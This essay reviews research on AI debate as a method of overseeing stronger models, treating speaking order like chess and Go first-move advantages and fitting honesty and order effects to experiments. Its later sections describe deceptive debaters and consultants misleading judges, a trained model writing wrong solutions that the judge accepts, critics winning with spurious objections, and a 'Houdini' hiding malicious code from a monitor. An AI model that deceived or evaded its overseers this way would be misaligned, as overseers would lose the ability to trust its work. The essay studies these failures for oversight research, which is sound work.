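Bidding removes the guesswork. The organiser fixes White's time, and each player secretly writes down the least time they would accept as Black. The lower bidder plays Black with the time they bid. At the 2010 US championship, White had an hour. Gata Kamsky bid 25 minutes, got Black and won the title with a draw.

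Players are strongly tempted to bid strategically here, because the lower bidder gets exactly the time they bid. The best bid is just below the opponent's, as long as it leaves enough time to play. In a 2023 game where White had 15 minutes, Hikaru Nakamura bid 8 minutes and 59 seconds, presumably because he expected Magnus Carlsen to bid nine minutes. Carlsen bid 8:58 and got the draw he needed. Bids like these show what each player expects the other to bid, but perhaps little about how much time would make the game fair.

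### Handicap stones

When two Go players differ in skill, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move. As a rule, each rank of difference is worth one stone, so a 3-kyu player gives a 7-kyu player four stones (a lower kyu number means a stronger player). If the players are only one rank apart, Black instead gives little or no komi.

The weaker player gets about half as much compensation for the first rank of difference as for each later one, because an extra stone is worth about twice as much as komi.

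To use handicap stones, the players must know the difference between their ranks, and the ranks must reflect their current strength. Amateur ranks work reasonably well, but professional ranks reward past achievements, and one rank may correspond to less than a third of a stone. A stone is worth more ranks on a smaller board, about 2.5 to 3 on a 13×13 board and about six on a 9×9 board, because White has fewer moves in which to catch up.

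Before the twentieth century, Japanese players sometimes offset smaller differences in skill by giving the weaker player Black in two games out of every three, without komi. The advantage of moving first served as the handicap.

### How players adapt

Komi changed the way people play Go. Without it, Black could aim for a safe win by about three points, and White had to disrupt Black's plans. With komi, a three-point lead on the board loses, so Black began to play more ambitiously. Openings also changed, and the 4-4 point replaced the 4-3 point as the most common first move in a corner.

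Komi also changed how White played. Sensei's Library, a Go reference site, notes that one opening pattern became less popular after komi because White no longer had to play so aggressively. When a reader objected that extra points can't make a good strategy worse, another replied that White had played aggressively only to make up for moving second. A player who is behind needs to take risks, even ones that lose points on average, but a player who is level doesn't.

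Komi changed which side can try to win by copying the opponent. Without komi, Black can play in the centre and then mirror White's moves, hoping that the central stone will decide an otherwise equal game. With komi, White wins an equal game, so White can copy instead and Black must find an advantage.

An organiser measures the advantage in games played under the old rule, but players would have played differently under the new one. According to a post by Fairbairn in sorin's thread, the Nihon Ki-in has argued that its win rates may be slightly distorted while players adjust to a new komi. The effect seems to have been small in Japan, since Black's yearly win rate shows no clear trend from 2003 to 2017.

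Styles also change for other reasons. *PGD* finds that after 2016, professionals' first 50 moves matched the choices of AI programs much more often. In Fairbairn's count of games from several countries, White won 52.8% in 2018, but had already won 52.1% in 2011, so AI may not explain White's lead. Either way, a fixed komi needs checking from time to time. Players who bid for komi can adjust their bids for a change in style at their next game.

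### What the successful corrections have in common

Corrections work well in these games partly because the goal is even chances. An organiser doesn't mind whether Black or White wins, as long as the better player usually does. Organisers who use handicap stones give up the aim of having the better player win more often. With the right number of stones, the weaker player wins half the games, so the result no longer shows who is stronger.

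The rules must also contain something that people can adjust in small steps. Go has points, football has yards and the chess clock has seconds. Hex has no points or clock to trade, but its many opening moves differ in strength. Without a range like this, Alice couldn't cut the pie evenly, however well she understood the game.

Finally, everyone can see who has the favoured role. Go players know who is Black before they agree on komi, whereas in a hidden-role game, openly compensating a player could expose a secret role. Speaking order in an AI debate is as visible as colour in Go, but to correct an advantage for honesty or lying, the judge would first have to know which debater was right.

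## Measuring speaking order separately from honesty

An experimenter can separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of honesty by comparing debates that differ in who speaks first. Rating models for chess can separate White's advantage from the players' strength in a similar way, by comparing games that differ in who plays White.

### The procedure

The experimenter needs questions with known answers to be sure which side is honest. On each question, the honest side speaks first in some debates and second in others, and each debater defends both answers. With two debaters, A and B, that makes four debates per question.

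| Debate | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, correct answer | B, wrong answer |
| 2 | B, wrong answer | A, correct answer |
| 3 | B, correct answer | A, wrong answer |
| 4 | A, wrong answer | B, correct answer |

Having A and B swap answers balances out any difference in skill between them. If both debaters are copies of one model, their skill is the same and two debates are enough. The judge should begin each debate with no memory of the others. An AI judge can do this, but a person would remember the question, so each version needs a different human judge.

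The experimenter then fits this equation to the results:

log-odds(honest side wins) = h + o·s + answer term

Here s is +1 when the honest side speaks second and −1 when it speaks first, h is the honesty effect, and o is the order effect. Speaking second instead of first raises a side's log-odds of winning by 2o. If the sides are otherwise equal, the second speaker's log-odds of winning are o.

Without the answer term, the fit needs only two win rates, one for each speaking order. The average of their log-odds is h, and half the difference between them is o.

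The answer term covers whatever makes one kind of answer easier to defend, true or not. On yes-or-no questions it could be a·t, where t is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The experimenter then needs questions of both kinds. Here is an invented set of results, showing how often the honest side wins:

| Correct answer | Honest side speaks first | Honest side speaks second |
|---|---|---|
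| Yes | 67% | 79% |
| No | 57% | 71% |

The four log-odds are 0.71 and 1.32 in the top row and 0.28 and 0.90 in the bottom row. Their average, 0.80, is h. The right-hand column is higher than the left by 0.62 on average, so o is half that, 0.31. The top row is higher than the bottom by 0.43 on average, so a is half that, 0.21. An experimenter who ran only the top right-hand cell would see the truth win 79% of the time, but h alone corresponds to a 69% win rate.

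This works for types of answers but not for individual answers. The experimenter can only hope that unusually easy or hard answers even out over many questions.

Chance affects h and o equally. Suppose the honest side wins a share p₁ of n₁ debates when it speaks first and p₂ of n₂ when it speaks second. Each estimate then has a standard error of

½ √( 1/(n₁p₁(1−p₁)) + 1/(n₂p₂(1−p₂)) )

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side. When the win rates are near 50%, measuring o to within 0.1 takes about 1,500 independent debates, half in each order.

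The equation also assumes that speaking second helps the honest side exactly as much as it would help the liar. Testing this requires a third win rate, from debates in which both sides write their speeches at the same time and half the judges read each side first. Neither side then has an advantage from order, so the honest side's log-odds of winning should be close to h. If they aren't, either the assumption is wrong or the change of format has altered the honesty effect.

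### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues varied the speaking order in their 2018 experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The judge was an image classifier trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random bright pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six.

The two debating programs took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, until the judge had seen four or six pixels. The liar couldn't lie about a pixel, but it could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9.

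The researchers tried two sets of rules. With precommitment, each side named its digit at the start, and the judge picked whichever of the two fitted the revealed pixels better. Without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one.

The debaters chose each pixel by searching ahead through 10,000 simulated continuations rather than by learning from experience, and they could check how the judge would rule on any set of pixels. For the games with precommitment, the researchers tried all nine possible lies on each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. Because the search involves some luck, taking the best of nine results overstates the liar's strength, so the researchers averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest side's overall win rate with six pixels would have been 87.7% instead of 88.9%.

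| Pixels | Precommitment | Honest side wins, speaking first | Honest side wins, speaking second | h | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 2.09 | 0.15 |

In the games with six pixels and no precommitment, the honest side won 67.4% of debates when it spoke first and 81.5% when it spoke second. The log-odds are ln(0.674/0.326), or 0.73, and 1.48. Their average is 1.10, so with the order effect removed, the honest side would win about 75% of debates. Half their difference is 0.38, so between otherwise equal sides, the second speaker would win 59%, a lead of about 66 Elo points.

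With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest side won 51.0% of the debates in which it spoke first. An experimenter who ran only those debates might have concluded that truth has no advantage in this game. But the fit gives an honesty effect of 0.41, or a 60% win rate. That figure assumes that speaking second helps both sides equally. If it helped only the honest side, the honesty effect would be 0.04, and the experimenter's conclusion would be right.

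The order effect is positive in all four rows. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so if the researchers played every image in both orders, chance can't explain even the smallest gap. Irving and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the effect, which resembles Nash's argument about Hex but favours the second player. Suppose a debater has a strategy that always wins when moving first. The debater can use the same strategy when moving second, by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel each time and responding only to the earlier ones. The judge looks only at the finished set of pixels, which is the same as if the debater had gone first. Moving second is therefore at least as good as moving first, and the second player also chooses the last pixel after seeing all the others.

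Precommitment makes the order effect much smaller, presumably because a liar who has named a digit can't use a late pixel to switch to another. With six pixels, the gap between the two orders falls from 14.1 percentage points to 3.0, a factor of nearly five. In log-odds, the order effect falls by a factor of only about two and a half. The rest of the drop in percentage points comes from the honest side winning about 90% of the time, which leaves less room for anything to move the win rate.

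These win rates are averages over all ten digits, so they can't be used to estimate an answer term. The values of h therefore include the effects of the particular digits and of the rule that kept the honest side from showing the black background.

### An AI judge that reads arguments

The MNIST judge doesn't read arguments, so their order can't sway it. Carro and colleagues tested speaking order with language models that argued in words. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models for their views on each question, using different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent.

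The four models then debated each other in all six pairings. They were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words, and the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest speech before replying.

Each pairing had 290 debates, two for every question, with the models taking turns to speak first. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would rarely win more than 162 by chance. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most one-sided pairing. Since the questions have no known answers, these debates can show an order effect but not an honesty effect.

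The second speaker's success may also have come from the side it was given. The model that opened each debate chose which side to defend, and its opponent got the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of a judge who disagreed with it. A model that put duty above retribution, for instance, would face a vindictive judge. Openers often chose the side that would please this judge, even though they had earlier taken the opposite view. But the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such character and was instructed to be objective. If it shared the opinions that the models had given beforehand, the second speaker would often have been defending the side the judge already preferred, and would have won more often even if speaking order made no difference.

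The judge's prior beliefs seem to have mattered a lot, as Carro and colleagues also suggest. Across the twelve debates on each question, the judge chose the same side 85.9% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing.

This also complicates their finding that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, which held in consultancy as well as in debate. When the researchers asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare single arguments without telling it what the debater believed, it rated the arguments *against* the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. So the models may have won because the judge agreed with them, since they don't seem to have written better arguments for their own views. In an experiment with known answers, a judge who already leans towards the truth would raise h in the same way.

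A strong answer effect can also hide part of the order effect. Suppose that speaking second is worth 0.5 in log-odds, and that one side of each question is easier to defend and would win 86% of debates if order didn't matter. If the second speaker has the easier side half the time, it will win 56% of debates, compared with 62% if both sides were equally easy. Simply counting the second speaker's wins therefore understates the order effect, which is a good reason to include the answer term.

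Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which both models wrote at the same time. Each model defended both sides, and the judge read each debate in both orders. This design removes the problem of who chose the side, but it also removes the second speaker's extra chance to reply, so it can't measure how much that chance helps.

### People judging detective stories

Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect. In their detective debates, 63% of 179 participants were right when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, compared with 41% of 190 when it spoke second.

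The same fit gives an order effect of −0.45 and an honesty effect of 0.08, each with a margin of about 0.21. If the sides were otherwise equal, the first speaker would win 61% of debates. The truth had no clear advantage, and participants were right 52% of the time overall. In the 72 debates where neither side used rhetorical tricks, participants were right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, which gives a stronger order effect of −0.92.

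By this measure, speaking order had a larger effect than the rhetorical tricks, whose 8.6-point shift amounts to 0.37 in log-odds. A side using tricks won 67% of debates when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, so the tricks only offset the disadvantage of speaking second. The estimated effects of the four kinds of trick ranged from 7.1 points for logical fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but there were too few participants to show that any one kind worked by itself.

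The order effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. If the stories in which the accuser spoke first were easier, the results would look the same even without an order effect.

| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Participants who were right | Readers of the full story who found the culprit guilty | AI judges who were right |
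|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 82% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 88% | 5 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 66% | 3 of 6 |

The participants' figures come from the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. Accuracy varied widely even between stories with the same speaking order. If order had no effect and the stories differed only in difficulty, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest would both be in the group where the culprit's accuser speaks first. Liu and colleagues report a probability below one in a thousand, but that calculation treats the participants as independent and ignores which story they read.

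The explanations partly support the idea that the stories differed in difficulty. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's high heels left marks in the carpet, and 85% of the people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second, only three people mentioned physical evidence. Most relied on opportunity or suspicious behavior, which were poor guides.

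Other evidence suggests that the debates where the correct side (the one accusing the culprit) spoke second were not harder. The stories come from a website where readers vote on each suspect, and those readers found the two stories used in these debates slightly easier, if anything. But they saw the full story, while the participants saw only the debate. Six AI models provide a closer comparison, because they judged versions of the same four debates without rhetorical tricks. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. If the debates with the correct side second had been harder for everyone, the models should have done worse on them too.

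The first speaker probably has an advantage, but its size is very uncertain. Running each story in both orders would have resolved this uncertainty. The estimate for rhetorical tricks doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers rewrote each side in turn in every story.

### Groups without a judge

Speaking first also helps when AI agents discuss a question and then vote. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) formed groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the stronger model speaking either first or last.

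When the two sides had given different answers alone and the group settled on one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Treating the stronger model as the honest side gives an order effect of −0.51 on the log-odds scale. The groups were also slightly more accurate when the stronger model spoke first (68.8% versus 66.4%).

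These agents had no assigned answers to defend and could change their minds. Only the first speaker in the first round answered without hearing from anyone else, and later speakers could go along with what they had heard. In support of this explanation, telling the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised the share of disagreements it won by 9.6 percentage points, nearly half of what it had lost by not going first. In a debate with assigned sides, the opponent can't be won over, so speaking first can help in this way only by swaying the judge.

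The advantage of speaking first may fade in a longer discussion. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent discuss political questions in all six possible orders. Another model rated each agent's attitude on a seven-point scale. When the Republican spoke first, all three agents leaned further right in the opening statements and early rounds, and when the Democrat spoke first, they leaned further left. After ten rounds, the agents' closing attitudes were similar whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

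One elaborate format with AI judges had almost no order effect. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), two teams of agents argue over whether a news story is real or fake. Each side has an opening statement, a rebuttal, a free exchange and a closing statement. One judge then writes a neutral summary, and five others score the two sides on separate criteria, such as factual accuracy and the reliability of sources. When the researchers reversed the speaking order for 200 stories, only 12 verdicts changed. Even if all 12 changes had favoured the same speaking position, a side's win rate would have moved by just 6 percentage points. Some of the changes were probably random, since merely renaming the two sides changed 9 verdicts.

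### Why the direction differs

| Experiment | Who decides | Order effect (o) |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier that sees only the final pixels | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI judge | Favours the second speaker, but mixed with choice of side |
| Liu and colleagues | People | −0.45, from four stories |
| Xu and colleagues | The agents themselves, by vote | −0.51 |
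| Han and colleagues | Several AI judges, after a neutral summary | Close to zero |

A debater who speaks second has more information and often gets the last reply, while one who speaks first can shape how the judge, or the other agents, understand everything that follows. The order effect is the difference between these advantages, so its direction depends on which is larger in a particular format.

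In the MNIST game, speaking order gives an advantage only to the second player. The judge sees all the pixels at once, so the first player can't make a first impression, but the last player can see the other pixels before choosing one. The second speaker in Carro and colleagues' debates had a similar advantage because it could answer each speech right after its opponent made it.

In the detective debates, by contrast, the second speaker gained very little from going second, even though the sides alternated through openings, arguments and rebuttals as in an ordinary debate. The researchers decided in advance which facts each side would use. They told the model writing the main arguments not to respond to the other side, and in the rebuttals each side answered a fixed outline of its opponent's case instead of the actual speech. Because neither side could adapt to what the other had said, speaking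 order could affect the result only through the order in which people read the speeches, and any first impression would have favoured the first speaker.

The effect of speaking order depends on the judge as well as the format. In the four detective debates without rhetorical tricks, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, but the six AI models did so in 9 of 24 verdicts, or 38%. Both groups read the same words, so differences between the stories can't explain the contrast. There were only four debates, and the models' verdicts may not be independent, but the contrast is still a reason not to use AI judges to estimate an order effect in people.

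Even among AI agents, whether earlier or later views have more influence can depend on what "order" means. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents wrote their views independently, researchers changed only the order in which those views appeared, and the later views had more influence. In Xu and colleagues' own experiment, changing the order also changed what the agents went on to say.

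An experimenter therefore can't measure an order effect in one setting and use it to set komi in another. For example, the effect was 0.38 in the MNIST games with six pixels and no precommitment, so lowering the second speaker's log-odds by that amount would give equal sides even chances in those games. In the detective debates, the second speaker already wins only 39% of the time when the sides are equal, and the same correction would lower that to 30%.

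The correction would fail even within the MNIST experiment. With precommitment, the second speaker wins 54% of six-pixel debates between equal sides, and the correction would reduce that to 44%. The first speaker would then have a larger advantage than the second speaker had before. This would happen even though only one rule had changed and the judge, images and debaters were the same.

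## Measuring whether truth or lying has the advantage

If an experimenter knows the right answers and balances the speaking order, the log-odds of the honest side's win rate give a rough estimate of the honesty effect, h. But a single win rate doesn't show whether the advantage of truth grows or shrinks as debaters improve. Consultancy also has no equivalent win rate, because the honest side has no opponent. Researchers have developed a separate measure for each problem.

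### Two Elo ratings for each debater

Khan and colleagues give every debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 has the wrong one, the predicted chance that debater 1 wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((W₂ − C₁)/400))

Here C₁ is debater 1's rating when it argues for correct answers, and W₂ is debater 2's rating when it argues for wrong ones. The gap between a debater's own two ratings, C − W, measures how much arguing for the correct answer helps it. Dividing the gap by 174 converts it to log-odds, the scale of h.

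Here are invented ratings for two debaters:

| Debater | Rating with correct answers | Rating with wrong answers | Gap | Predicted judge accuracy against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 40 | 160 | 71.5% |
| Weak | 60 | −40 | 100 | 64.0% |

When the two debaters meet, the strong one wins 80% of the time when it has the correct answer and 47% when it has the wrong one. Its overall win rate of 63.5% reflects its skill and doesn't measure whether truth has an advantage. The separate ratings show that truth helps both debaters and helps the strong one more.

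The gap still reflects more than honesty, because correct answers may be easier to defend for other reasons and a debater's habits also matter. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and reduced the problem by choosing the most tempting wrong answer to each question. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models also argue more persuasively for what they believe. On easy questions, models usually believe the correct answer.

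### What an agent gains by telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure that works with or without an opponent. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer. The agent score difference is

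ln p(true) − ln p(false)

If the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the agent score difference is ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from different runs. But if two identical debaters write at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater we call the agent, so p(false) is 1 − p(true), and the agent score difference is the log-odds that the judge gives to the truth.

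Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed the measure because judge accuracy can make a useless protocol look good. In their example, the agent chooses its own answer and the judge believes whatever the agent says. The table compares this protocol with their 0.8 and 0.6 example and with a debate in which the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.8.

| Protocol | p(true) | p(false) | Agent score difference | Judge's average probability for the truth if agents are truthful 90% of the time | The same if agents always lie |
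|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| One agent, sceptical judge | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 76% | 40% |
| Debate between equals | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |

When most agents are truthful, a judge who believes everything looks best. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time when it could choose which answer to defend, so a trusting judge would have scored over 90% without providing any oversight. The problem shows up in the agent score difference, which is zero for such a judge because an agent gains nothing by telling the truth.

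Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some of which had calculators, as the agents. To avoid infinite scores when a judge is certain, they replaced the logarithmic score with twice the difference between p(true) and p(false), which ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters wrote at the same time. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37.

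They also scored the judge without help, by measuring how much an agent would gain from giving the answer the judge already favoured. The result was 1.24, so most of debate's score came from what the judge already knew, and the arguments added less than 0.2. Consultancy scored far lower than the judge did without help. A judge who read one argument and asked no questions scored 1.23, so the conversation seems to have caused the drop. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking to the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

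### Stronger debaters on a reading task

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used their ratings to test whether the truth becomes more or less likely to win as debaters become more persuasive. The questions were about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. Without help, GPT-4-class judges answered 48% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing between the two answers.

The researchers built twenty debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Others revised their arguments after criticism. Each debater played four matches in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The two debaters in each match wrote at the same time, and the judge read every transcript in both orders, so any order effect cancelled out.

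Models had higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' overall rating. When GPT-4-Turbo chose the best of 16 arguments at each turn, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 75.6% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 196 Elo points, or an h of 1.13. The trend also held for two other AI judges, though they were less accurate.

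In consultancy, by contrast, as consultants became more persuasive, those with wrong answers gained more than those with correct answers, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest assistants start out bad at defending wrong answers, so they have more room to improve at it. The same models didn't show this trend in debate, presumably because an opponent with access to the story could answer the improved lies.

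I would expect part of the upward trend even if truth had no deeper advantage.

If two debaters convey nothing about the story, the judge has to guess, so accuracy starts near 50% and can only rise as they convey more. In the experiment, accuracy rose to about 76%, but the results can't show whether it would keep rising with much better debaters. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same.

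### Human debaters and better liars

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used the same kind of reading task with people as debaters, most of them from a university debating team. It also included debates and consultancies by GPT-4, so it compared skilled and unskilled liars. People judged all the debates and consultancies.

Judges were right in 78% of the 87 GPT-4 debates, compared with 84% of the 154 debates between people. In consultancy, they were right more often with GPT-4 (80%) than with people (74%), because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When it argued for a wrong answer, judges believed it only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

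Using the share of verdicts in place of the judge's probabilities gives approximate agent score differences for all four conditions:

| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 1.74 | 0.79 |
| Debate | 1.27 | 1.66 |

The figure for human consultants assumes that they lied exactly half the time. By this measure, consultancy rewarded GPT-4 for telling the truth more than debate did. An overseer who tested only GPT-4 might have picked consultancy, which would have been the wrong choice once the system learned to lie as well as a person. The samples are small, and the six-point difference between human and GPT-4 debates could be due to chance.

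The judges' errors also suggest that greater skill would help the honest side in debate but the liar in consultancy. In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a lying consultant, and a more skilled liar would presumably hide it better.

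However, a more skilled debater would also lie better. The researchers warn that strong deceptive strategies may exist that their debaters failed to find, or that the debaters may have given up too easily. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because a reader would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. The researchers propose putting much more pressure on AI debaters to win, to reveal any such strategies.

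The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues applied that kind of pressure. A model that trained alone learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less. With a critic limited to 150 words, the verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

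The critic that won almost every time before the word limit gained nothing by being truthful, just like an agent whose judge believes everything. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. More pressure to win can therefore erase the advantage of truth, depending on the rules.

### When the judge has the same information

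In the reading task, the honest debater can show the judge a passage the judge has never seen. Two studies from 2026 removed this source of help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. One model proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so consultancy didn't have its usual handicap.

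They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic | Judge checked the solution, without a critic | Judge checked the solution, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
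| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. Neither of the last two changes was significant.

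Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and failed for the other two. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and since the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which one matters more.

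Where critics helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit, so extra computation alone doesn't explain it.

The result is encouraging, but it mostly concerns honest criticism. When critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution rather than invented objections to a good one. The experiment therefore shows that some judges can make use of the truth, but it provides little evidence about how they would cope with a critic trying hard to mislead them.

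The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues assigned one side to lie. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The debaters wrote at the same time, and the researchers used every debate in both orders. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Change in log-odds |
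|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −1.06 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, though not significantly.

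Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement in 79% of debates, so by a simple win rate the truth had a large advantage. But it was right more often before the debate, so the arguments on balance moved it towards the lie. The debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but their final accuracy of 57.6% corresponds to 53 of 92 people, and the 95% interval of about 48% to 68% includes 50%. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the arguments needs to ask the judge for an answer before the debate too.

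Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, while most people did not. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' condition that the critic must know more than the judge. A very weak judge, such as Gemma-3-4B, may instead be unable to evaluate what it reads.

Kenton and colleagues found signs of that problem in 2024, when they read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the lie, but this didn't change the verdict. In half of the 12 general-knowledge debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found an interpretation that supported its answer.

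Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts after the debate, having instructed some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge who was right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while the only judge who was wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. The gap was reversed in panels of different models. The result from the Claude panels is weak evidence that lies are more persuasive, because the difference wasn't significant after accounting for the judges' confidence, and judges given false beliefs may have followed that instruction more stubbornly.

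### When the system outgrows its overseer

Debate is supposed to keep working when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how the outcome changes with the ability of each side. The researchers treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch deception, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdini. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating in each role and compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by people's preferences between chatbots' answers.

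On a set of questions that people often get wrong, better models were better judges, but better debaters were no more successful at misleading the judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. The result for debaters differs from that of Khan and colleagues, who found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. Engels and colleagues consider the lack of effect expected when both debaters improve together.

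In other games, the stronger system did gain an advantage. In one, the Houdini hid a malicious change in a computer program, and its success rose faster with ability than the Guard's did.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then oversaw an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but it takes more of them to reach a model of the same strength.

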